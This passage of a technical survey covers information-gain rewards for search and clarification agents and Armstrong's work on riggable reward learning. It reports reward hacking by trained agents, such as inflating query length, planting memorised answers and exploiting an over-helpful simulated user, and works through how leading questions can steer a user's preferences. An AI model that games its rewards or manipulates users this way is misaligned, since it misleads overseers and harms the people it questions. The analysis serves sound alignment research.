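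In one example, the question was who directed the film that won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 1994. One attempt searched for that year's winner and found a document naming both *Forrest Gump* and its director, Robert Zemeckis, but answered with the name of a producer. Another searched for "best picture movies" and guessed Steven Spielberg. Both attempts scored zero, so the scores did not favor the better query.

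### A reward for each turn

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), score every turn. After each one, they append the reference answer to a copy of the transcript and record the probability that the agent's model gives to each of its tokens. The agent itself never sees this copy. For an answer with L tokens, a₁ to a_L, the score after turn t is

sₜ = (1/L) Σ log P(aⱼ | question, turns 1 to t, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

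and the reward for the turn is sₜ − sₜ₋₁. Apart from the division by L, this is the improvement in the model's log score. The final turn instead earns a score for how many words the agent's answer shares with the reference answer.

One training question asked when the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp was born. The answer was 22 November 1610. The table shows the rewards Wang and colleagues report, in natural logarithms. The probabilities are per-token averages based on an assumed starting value of 0.30.

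| Turn | What the search found | Reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Augusta Marie's own dates of birth and death | −0.39 | 0.20 |
| 2 | The names of her parents | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Her mother's date of birth | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The first search misled the model, perhaps because it returned the daughter's birthday. The rewards telescope, so they add up to 0.84, the logarithm of the ratio of the last probability to the first. The agent therefore cannot increase its total reward by misleading itself and then recovering.

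IGPO also credits each turn with the rewards that follow it. Leaving aside the final answer, the three turns receive 0.84, 1.23 and 0.78, so the first search still gets some credit for leading to the second. But before adding up the rewards, the algorithm subtracts their average across all attempts at the question, so the cancellation no longer holds. If the average gain is negative, a turn that adds nothing counts as better than average, and the agent can benefit from taking more such turns.

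Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the rise in plain probability, a kind of reward that encourages forecasters to exaggerate. Rewarding the rise in log probability worked slightly better, raising a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 59.4 to 60.2. They attribute the difference to numerical stability.

### What the reference answer settles

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first is correct. It then reads a misleading document and changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The entropy of its probabilities falls by 0.99 bits, so an entropy reward would be positive. But a reward based on the reference answer would be strongly negative, because the log probability of the correct answer falls by 3 bits.

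In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), who designed InfoReasoner, prove that an agent with consistent Bayesian updating never expects a negative gain from an observation. The proof is short because they consider only measures of uncertainty that cannot rise on average, and entropy qualifies because of conservation of expected evidence. They acknowledge that language models are not perfect Bayesians and that a misleading document can make the actual gain negative. They regard this negative gain as a useful penalty.

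For training, InfoReasoner replaces entropy with the log probability of the correct answer, because a model could earn the entropy reward by becoming confidently wrong. It samples 12 answers with the retrieved documents and 12 without them, then groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". The reward is how much the documents raise the log probability of the group that matches the reference answer. IGPO instead scores only the reference answer's exact wording.

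Neither method can correct a reference answer that is wrong or incomplete. One question used to train IGPO was "Who is the author of Childhood?", with Leo Tolstoy as the reference answer. The agent found a different book called *Childhood*, by Nathalie Sarraute, and received a reward of −0.81 for a search that produced a correct answer. Wang and colleagues found many such questions in the training data and consider them the main reason IGPO sometimes does worse than training on final answers alone. IGPO did worse on 3.6% of test questions and better on 48.3%.

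### Gains from the agent's own words

IGPO scores a transcript that includes the agent's reasoning as well as the documents, so the agent can change its reward by what it writes. If the agent picks one of two equally likely answers at random and treats its own note of the choice as evidence, it loses more reward when the guess is wrong than it gains when the guess is right. Scoring against the reference answer therefore discourages unfounded guesses.

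If training repeats the same questions, the agent can memorise an answer, write it in its reasoning before searching, and earn the reward without any new evidence. This doesn't teach the agent how to search. The agent might also earn reward by listing likely answers or by writing dates in the reference answers' format. Some gains from reasoning are legitimate, because thinking can reveal what the documents already imply, but the reward does not separate these from the others.

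Wang and colleagues conclude that their reward is "not subject to reward hacking", meaning that the agent cannot exploit it. They point out that training on gain alone did not collapse and slightly outperformed training on final answers alone, with an average score of 53.5 versus 51.9. This is evidence against severe exploitation, but not against milder forms.

They also checked whether the agent's reasoning supported its answers, using questions that it and an agent trained without the gain reward had both answered correctly. They removed the final answers from the transcripts and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the reasoning. It succeeded for 92% of the transcripts from the agent trained on gain and 89% of the others. However, reasoning that merely asserted the right answer would also pass this test.

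*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) leaves the agent's words out of the calculation. The agent chooses which passages to read from a fixed collection, and a frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of the reference answer given only the question and the passages read so far. The agent can therefore influence the scorer only through its choice of passages. In the Intuitor experiments, by contrast, a model learned to exploit a frozen scorer by appending a problem it had already solved.

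### Comparing with random documents

A document can also change a model's probabilities just by making the transcript longer. IG-Search therefore compares the documents that a search returned with documents from searches on other questions:

gain = log P(answer | real documents) − average log P(answer | random documents)

The average covers three random sets of documents. Liang and colleagues note that this measure compares the likelihoods of one known answer and is not information gain in Shannon's sense. One of their questions asked for the father of the "father of modern experimental psychology", who is Wilhelm Wundt. The correct answer, Maximilian Wundt, had an average log probability per token of −1.82 with the real documents and −3.54 with random ones, a gain of 1.72.

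A three-billion-parameter model answered 43.0% of test questions correctly when the baseline used random documents. Accuracy fell to 41.4% when Liang and colleagues instead used the lowest-ranked results for the same query, probably because those documents were still partly relevant. With no documents in the baseline, accuracy was 40.3%, the same as without any gain reward.

The agent's reasoning and query appear on both sides of the comparison, so IG-Search does not credit a search for a guess the agent made beforehand. The agent also summarizes the documents, and the random sets come with their own summaries, so a good summary could raise the gain. When Liang and colleagues kept the agent's summary on both sides, accuracy was 42.8%, so the summary made little difference.

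The agent also exploited the reward by writing abnormally long queries. Without a correction for length, every token in a query received the full bonus, so a 20-token query received four times the total bonus of a 5-token query that found the same documents. The agent's accuracy fell to 40.8%. Dividing the bonus by the length of the query solved this.

Counting negative gains in full caused the opposite problem. The agent searched less and less to avoid them, and its accuracy dropped to 39.1%, below the result without a gain reward. Liang and colleagues therefore reduced negative gains to a tenth of their size. Weighting losses less than gains can reward an agent for losing knowledge and regaining it, as clipping does. The danger is smaller here because each bonus goes only to the query that produced the gain, so a bad search isn't rewarded for leaving the next one more to gain.

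Small gains were unreliable when the model already knew the answer. A sensible search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed had a gain of −0.24, because the documents mentioned 1887 as well as the correct year, 1889. IG-Search treats any gain between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero. Without this rule, accuracy was 41.6%.

Liang and colleagues also measured how often the retrieved documents contained the reference answer, a check that does not depend on the model's probabilities. The agent trained with IG-Search found such documents more often than two comparison agents. It also made fewer unnecessary searches, averaging 1.3 on questions that needed only one fact, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine, the method IG-Search builds on. On questions that needed several facts, the averages were 2.4 for IG-Search and 2.3 for AutoRefine.

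### Rewarding the agent that writes the questions

Some teams train two models together, a writer that produces questions and a solver that answers them. One such method, Dr. Zero, rewards the writer for questions that are difficult for the solver. Many of these questions are supposed to require facts from several documents, but Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dr. Free* that the writer often produced them without searching. When they reran Dr. Zero with two models, the weaker writer made no searches for 99.995% of its supposedly multi-step questions, and the stronger made none for 85%. The answer was already in the writer's starting passage in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively.

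Dr. Free instead gives the writer a chain of linked facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, with a passage about each entity. The last entity is the answer. A frozen model then calculates

gain = log P(answer | question, all passages) − highest log P(answer | question, shortcut)

For a multi-step question, the shortcuts are to use no passages, the starting passage alone, the results of a single search, or any one passage from the chain. Suppose the log probability is −0.2 with all the passages. If the best shortcut gives −2.2, the gain is 2.0, and the question requires several passages. If one passage alone gives −0.3, the gain is only 0.1, even if the question is very hard for a model with no documents.

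The writer receives only positive gains, smoothly capped at 3. It must also meet the format requirements and base the answer on a suitable passage. The frozen model scores each question once, so the writer cannot lose a gain and earn it again.

Qian and colleagues checked for shortcuts by having a judge model try to answer 100 questions from each method with limited information. The middle column shows results for a version that used the same chains of facts but rewarded difficulty.

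| Information the judge could use | Dr. Zero | Chains with difficulty reward | Dr. Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| Starting passage only | 81% | 20% | 3% |
| Results of one search | 65% | 45% | 2% |
| One part of the chain | 88% | 51% | 5% |

The audit checks only the four kinds of shortcut that the reward penalises, so it does not rule out others. The list of shortcuts has to be thorough. When Qian and colleagues removed the starting passage from the list, the solver's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 31.6%, below the 34.3% it reached with the difficulty reward.

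### Task results

The next table compares each method with a version that lacks the gain reward. Scores are averages over the same seven question sets. The IGPO scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, and the others give the percentage of exact matches.

| Method | Parameters | Without gain reward | With gain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO | 3 billion | 32.3 | 48.9 |
| IGPO | 7 billion | 51.9 | 60.2 |
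| InfoReasoner | 3 billion | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| IG-Search | 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Dr. Free | 3 billion | 34.3 (difficulty reward) | 37.5 |

Scores can't be compared across rows, even where the measure is the same. AutoRefine with a three-billion-parameter base model scored 40.5% in the comparison by Liang and colleagues but only 21.7% in the one by Hu and colleagues. Within each row, the gain reward helped. IGPO helped the smaller model more, probably because a weaker model more often fails every attempt at a question and then learns nothing from final answers.

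The size of some improvements is uncertain. Hu and colleagues tried six weights for the gain reward, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and obtained accuracies of 29.9%, 32.7%, 31.5%, 34.6%, 30.4% and 32.0%. Every positive weight gave higher accuracy than zero, but the irregular pattern suggests chance contributed to the peak at 0.6. Liang and colleagues repeated their main comparison with three random seeds, and the advantage over AutoRefine remained.

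Later methods still use reference answers. *A²TGPO* (2026) keeps IGPO's reward, which is calculated from the agent's own probabilities. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to decide which unfinished searches to continue during training. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) adds information gain to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher.

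### Gain as a stand-in for correctness

A high gain does not guarantee a correct answer, because an agent can find good evidence and still answer wrongly. Dou compared gain with correctness in 3,972 attempts from different stages of CIGPO's training. An answer counted as correct if its word-overlap score was above 0.5, and as wrong if the score was zero. Gains are measured in natural logarithms and summed over each attempt.

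| Outcome | Attempts | Mean total gain | Mean number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Invalid format | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

Gain is higher when the agent's answer is correct, but still clearly positive when it is wrong. A gain of 2.10 means the reference answer has become about eight times as probable. If its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.08, the evidence has helped a great deal, but the agent will probably still answer incorrectly. An agent that starts at 0.5 can gain at most 0.69, even if it ends up certain of the correct answer.

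Attempts with an invalid format had a higher mean gain than wrong answers, although they scored zero on the task. But they also took more turns, and dividing mean gain by the mean number of turns gives about 1.5 for invalid formats, 1.6 for wrong answers and 2.7 for correct ones. Dou concludes that finding evidence and formatting an answer are partly separate skills, and suggests excluding badly formatted turns from the gain reward.

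Dou also cautions that a higher gain may reflect an easier question rather than better reading. If one passage states the answer outright, almost any agent that opens it will score a high gain and answer correctly. The table pools all the questions, so it cannot separate this effect from skill. Training is less vulnerable to this problem because GRPO compares attempts at the same question.

CIGPO's task results are also hard to attribute to information gain. When Dou trained a model on final answers alone, its word-overlap score peaked at 0.430 after 50 steps. By step 150, every answer had an invalid format and received the same penalty, so the model had no better attempts to learn from. With the gain reward, the score reached 0.518 after 200 steps. Dou suggests that variation in the rewards may matter more than what they measure, in which case another per-turn reward might also have prevented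 the collapse. Dou ran each method once. The model made only two attempts at each question, which made identical scores more likely.

Even in the successful run, the word-overlap score rose from 0.432 to 0.518 between steps 100 and 200, while the share of answers that matched the reference exactly fell from 24.2% to 15.0%. Dou attributes this to the agent finding more of the relevant content but wording its answers less precisely.

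## Agents that question people who can be led

The way an agent phrases a question can change both a person's answer and what she wants afterwards, whereas searching a document doesn't change its words. An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about a user could therefore earn that reward either by finding out what she wants or by leading her to want something predictable.

In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's post *Reward function learning* (2018), around 1 May of that year, Armstrong and a commenter debated whether conservation of expected evidence prevents an AI from leading the people it questions. The commenter suggested that an AI could learn people's values by asking them to rate possible situations, and should choose the situations whose ratings would be most informative. Armstrong objected that the AI might look for a series of questions likely to end with the person asking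 for a lobotomy and permanent drugged pleasure. The commenter answered that a question is not informative if the AI already knows the answer. They added that if the part of the AI that scores situations obeys conservation of expected evidence, it can never expect a series of questions to raise or lower a score on average. Armstrong replied that this was precisely his definition of an "unriggable" learning process. But his post also describes an unriggable process that an agent can still manipulate.

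### What a leading question earns

Suppose a user is about to choose between two plans, A and B, and is equally likely to prefer either. The agent can ask her a neutral question, which she answers correctly 80% of the time, before she chooses the plan she prefers. The agent can expect to gain 0.278 bits from her answer, as it would from any other test that is right 80% of the time.

An agent can tell a user that most people like her choose plan A, then ask whether to go ahead. Suppose this makes her choose A 99% of the time, whichever plan she preferred before, and that she gives the same reply in every case. The agent learns nothing about her earlier preference, yet its uncertainty about her final choice falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits.

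| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Information about her earlier preference | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| Fall in uncertainty about her final choice, measured from before the agent picked its question | 0.278 bits | 0.919 bits |
| The same fall, measured from the agent's belief once it had picked its question | 0.278 bits | 0 |
| Chance that she ends up with the plan she did not prefer | 0% | 50% |

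The third row is zero for the leading question because an agent that knows the question's effect can predict her choice as soon as it decides to ask, and nothing it hears afterwards changes that prediction. Conservation of expected evidence limits what an agent can expect from its observations but not what it can bring about by acting. A designer who measures uncertainty from before the agent picked its question rewards the agent both for what it learns and for its influence on her choice.

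Scoring the agent's predictions against her final choice does not help, because the agent is right to be 99% confident about that choice. Its expected log loss also falls by 0.919 bits, as it does for an agent that switches off a lamp to make its prediction come true. The designer would need to score the agent against a record of her preference from before the conversation. If the agent used its 99% as its prediction of that earlier preference, its expected log loss would rise from 1 bit to 3.33 bits.

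Weaker influence is also rewarded. A question that leads 60% of the people who preferred B to switch to A, and doesn't affect the others, makes A 80% likely and scores 0.278 bits, the same as the neutral question.

Measuring from the later belief works only if the agent knows that its question is leading. The commenter wanted an AI that does not anticipate the manipulative effects of its questions. Suppose such an agent believes that every answer is 80% reliable, and the leading question makes the user say "A" 99% of the time. The agent's belief in A moves from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, and in both cases the agent measures a loss reduction of 0.278 bits. The agent obeys conservation of expected evidence by its own probabilities, but its average belief in A rises to 0.79. Its true expected log loss about the user's earlier preference rises from 1 bit to 1.32.

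Training by trial and error reinforces whatever earned more reward, whether or not the agent foresaw why. If the designer rewards accurate predictions of the final choice, training can favour leading questions even though this agent would not plan to lead anyone.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that have to learn their own reward function, the rule that determines how much each outcome is worth, while already acting on it. A learning process takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives each possible reward function R a probability. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if

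Σ P(h | π) e(h) is the same for every policy π

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The condition must hold from every point in the history onwards. The agent then cannot push the average result in the direction it would like, and Armstrong and colleagues note that the successive averages form a martingale.

A process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning a fact about the world that the agent cannot affect. Let μ stand for a possible environment. There must be probabilities P(R | μ) such that

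P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can change how much it finds out about μ, but the link between μ and R does not depend on them.

In one example, a child choosing between careers as a banker and a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final.

| What the parents would say | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Yes | Yes |
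| Either thing, each with probability ½, independently of each other | Yes | No |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

When the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of becoming a banker whichever parent it asks, so it cannot shift the average. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on whom it asks. The two answers cannot both reveal a fact about the right career that was fixed in advance, so the process is influenceable.

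An agent can exploit this freedom. In *Reward function learning*, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant answers at random, and the robot adopts the first answer it hears. Each person is equally likely to give either answer, so the robot can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask, and the process is unriggable. The robot's best policy is still to ask the infant, because the infant is nearer.

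Armstrong and colleagues give a more extreme example with chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

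Riggable processes can make an agent do things that are bad for every goal it might have. Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Under the banker goal, becoming a banker earns 10 points. Under the doctor goal, becoming a doctor earns 1. Asking the mother loses 1 point under either goal. The child asks the mother and scores 9, because asking the father would give it the doctor's goal and a score of 1. Yet under either goal, the child would score one point more by asking the father and then pursuing the same career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never wastes reward in this way. For every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy waste reward.

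They also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has the same average as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. For the independent parents, the matching uninfluenceable process assigns an even mixture of the two goals to worlds where the parents disagree. In worlds where both would say "banker", it assigns 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The two processes lead to the same behaviour, so using the uninfluenceable one does not stop an agent from asking whichever parent is nearer.

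Being uninfluenceable is not enough either. Armstrong's post points out that a robot is uninfluenceable if it always asks the infant, or if it learns what the adult wants and does the opposite. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post about the paper, gives the example of an agent rewarded for how much its human teacher smiles. The agent may have no influence over whether this is its goal, but the goal gives it a reason to influence the teacher.

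### What the user would have chosen

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the agent learn about an answer that it cannot affect. If a designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the designer instead specifies the reward that someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own.

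Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea in a small grid with money in one direction, a stethoscope in another, the father one square away and the mother two. Reaching the money was worth 10 points to a banker, reaching the stethoscope was worth 1 point to a doctor, and every step subtracted 0.1 points. The ordinary agent valued both goals equally until it heard its first answer, which it then adopted. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, which they also used as the correct standard.

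| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own expected score | Its score by the correct standard | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
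| The same, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent makes a trip to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would replace its mixed goal with one worth much less. It does as well as the counterfactual agent only when the parents are sure to agree and the process is uninfluenceable.

For the user with two plans, the repair would score the agent on the plan she would have chosen if it had asked nothing, so the leading question would not improve its score. But good questions also change what people choose. Suppose she would have chosen A, and a question about foreign travel reminds her of a trip that only B covers. Scoring the agent on her original choice would count this help as an error.

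Armstrong raised this difficulty in the 2018 exchange. When an AI asks someone about her preferences, both learn about them, and she also forms new ones. Armstrong argued that forming new preferences is essential, because people's existing ones are contradictory and incomplete, but also gives an AI a way to manipulate people. No clear definition separates such manipulation from helping someone work out what she wants. The commenter agreed that people need to form new preferences, but thought the AI did not have to predict them and could instead act on its best current guess and accept whatever changes people made. Armstrong and colleagues later wrote that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

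### Agents that stop asking

A simpler problem with current language-model agents is that they often act before finding out what the user wants. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to training on final outcomes alone. An agent that asks a good question and then fails the task gets the same reward as one that fails without asking anything. Early in training with Qwen2.5-7B, all the attempts in a group had the same outcome in 31% to 76% of groups, depending on the benchmark, so the agent had nothing to learn from those groups. Under UserRL, an existing method that trains on task rewards, conversations on two benchmarks became shorter from the start of training, and agents often acted without enough information.

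InfoPO adds a reward for questions whose answers affect what the agent does next. After the user replies, the agent writes its next action. The training program then calculates how probable the same action would have been if the reply had been "No information found":

reward = average over the action's tokens of [log P(token | reply) − log P(token | "No information found")]

Unlike gain scored on a reference answer, this reward does not depend on whether the action is right. Kong and colleagues prove that its expected value equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. However, their proof compares the agent's behaviour after a particular reply with its average behaviour over all possible replies, while the formula uses a fixed placeholder. With the placeholder,

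expected reward = mutual information + KL(average behaviour ‖ behaviour after the placeholder)

ignoring the division by the number of tokens. The extra term is never negative, and it can be large if every reply pushes the agent the same way.

Suppose the agent always books the plan the user names, and books either plan with equal probability when it gets the placeholder. Any reply that names a plan then earns 1 bit. If a neutral question leads her to name each plan half the time, the reply carries 1 bit of information about what the agent will do. If a leading question makes her name A 99% of the time, the reply carries only 0.08 bits but still earns 1 bit. The information reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the neutral question.

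InfoPO also rewards task success. It gives the information reward the most weight when all attempts at a task have the same outcome, and less as the outcomes differ more. The table shows average scores across three benchmarks, which cover user requests, collaborative programming and customer service.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best alternative training method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
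| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Information and task rewards, fixed weights | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Full InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The information reward helps when combined with the task reward. On its own, it improved one model slightly and left the other slightly worse than before training.

### A test for vague questions

Kong and colleagues checked whether their reward encourages vague questions, which might draw long replies that change the agent's next action without helping with the task. They compared targeted questions, which asked about details the task required, with generic open ones. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% contained targeted questions and 12.4% generic ones. The correlation between reply length and reward was only 0.157.

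The two shares depend partly on how common each kind of question was, so they do not measure the reward per question. But targeted questions also did better when Kong and colleagues compared replies of similar length. When they fixed the weight on the information reward, generic questions became much more common, and conversations and replies grew longer. The protection against vagueness therefore comes partly from the task reward.

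A leading question would pass this test. "You'd like the morning flight, wouldn't you?" would count as targeted because it asks about a detail that the task requires. The test shows that the reward depends on more than reply length, but it was not designed to detect influence.

### Gain measured on the user's goal

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a clarifier, a separate model that helps an agent handle customer requests. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as an order database, the clarifier can ask the user a question or stay silent. Its reward is zero if it stays silent. Otherwise, the reward has the same form as IGPO's, with the user's true goal, which the benchmark supplies, as the reference answer.

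This reward depends on who answers the questions. Deng and colleagues found that if the simulated user is too helpful and reveals the goal when asked generic questions, the clarifier tends to exploit this without learning to ask good questions. They therefore trained it with a strict simulated user that gives details only when asked specific and relevant questions.

The next table shows results for a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters. Training used only retail tasks. Each success rate is the average of the rates on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

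| Clarifier | Success rate | Average questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded for a judge model's rating of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the goal's probability after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Rewarded for the rise in the goal's probability | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The clarifier trained on information gain asked the fewest questions and was the only one that did better than having no clarifier. The improvement is small, about two extra tasks in each set. In tests with five agents, the method raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task.

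The poor result for the fourth clarifier in the table is puzzling. The training algorithm compares several questions asked in the same situation, and the goal's prior probability is the same for all of them, so subtracting it should not change how the questions rank. The two versions may have treated silence differently, or the gap may be partly chance.

### Measuring the gain with a separate model

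The clarifier's reward depends on probabilities from its own model, so errors in the model's beliefs can distort the reward. *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) gives an example of how large these errors can be. In a guessing game, a language model learned that a mystery person was known for contributions to the arts but not to science, and 93 of its 200 guesses were Vincent van Gogh. If the model took that frequency as its real probability, asking "Is it van Gogh?" would seem to be worth almost 1 bit. If the true probability were 1%, the question would be worth 0.08 bits.

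Rainforth's method, BED-LLM, needs no further training. It draws a varied list of possible answers from the model, removes duplicates and any that conflict with earlier replies, and treats the rest as equally likely. It then asks the question with the highest expected information gain about the answer. With GPT-4o and a list of celebrities, it succeeded in 86% of games. Success fell to 52% when the researchers used the model's raw beliefs, and to 64% when they chose the question whose reply was hardest to predict. A reply can be unpredictable and still give no information about the quantity of interest, such as someone's taste in films, for the same reason that KL-KSA learns nothing from a random screen.

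Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, use a separate model to train the agent that asks the questions. They fix a list of possible answers to the game Twenty Questions, treat them as equally likely at the start, and have a larger language model estimate the probability of each reply for each possible answer. The agent's reward is the question's expected information gain under these probabilities, given the earlier replies. If 16 animals remain and a question splits them evenly, the reward is 1 bit. If the question singles out one animal, the reward is 0.34 bits. If the probabilities of the replies to "Is it cute?" are the same for every animal, the reward is zero.

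The agent cannot raise this reward by becoming overconfident, because its own beliefs do not enter the calculation. The reward averages over all possible replies, so a lucky reply does not increase it. Kriz and colleagues found that averaging worked better than rewarding the gain from the actual reply. The trained agents improved on unfamiliar categories and on Medi-Q, a benchmark of clinical dialogues. But the calculation is exact only for the chosen list of answers and leaves out any others.

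A leading question also scores zero if the larger model accounts for the user saying "A" 99% of the time whatever she prefers. But if the larger model treats every answer as 80% reliable, the leading question scores 0.278 bits, the same as the neutral one. Moving the calculation out of the agent removes one source of false confidence, but the designer still needs an accurate model of how people respond to questions.

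### Simulated users and real people

Language models played the users in the experiments by Kong and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues. Rainforth's film recommendations went to 200 simulated personas, and Kriz and colleagues used a language model to estimate the replies in Twenty Questions. Kong and colleagues trained their agents with GPT-4o-mini as the user, then tested them with GPT-4.1 instead. Average scores rose slightly on two benchmarks and from 0.173 to 0.215 on the third, so the agents had not merely adapted to one simulator.

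A simulated user usually has a goal that was written down before the conversation, and the benchmark checks the result against that goal. An agent that talked the simulator into saying something else would fail the task, because the recorded goal would stay the same. The benchmark therefore includes the record of earlier preferences needed in the leading-question example. Outside a benchmark, a company may have only the user's final choice or her satisfaction with it, and the agent can influence both.

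Agents can learn to influence a simulated user when influence is the goal. In PersuadeGym, one of InfoPO's training tasks, the agent argues for a position and scores by bringing the simulated user towards it. Training with InfoPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.289 to 0.535. RAGEN, a method without the information reward, reached 0.548, so that reward was not needed for persuasion. The result does not show that agents use persuasion when their task is to find out what someone wants. But Deng and colleagues' clarifier did exploit an over-helpful simulator, and an agent could exploit an easily led person in a similar way.

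Researchers could randomly assign people to receive a neutral question, the agent's own question or no question, and then compare their choices. If 50% choose A without a question and 99% choose it after the agent's, the agent's question has changed their choices. Much like the test for an unriggable process, this comparison checks whether the average depends on what the agent does, so it misses changes in individual choices that cancel out. A confusing question that made everyone choose at random would leave the average at 50%, although half of the people would end up with the plan they did not prefer. Detecting this requires a record of each person's earlier preference, and asking for it could influence the later choice.
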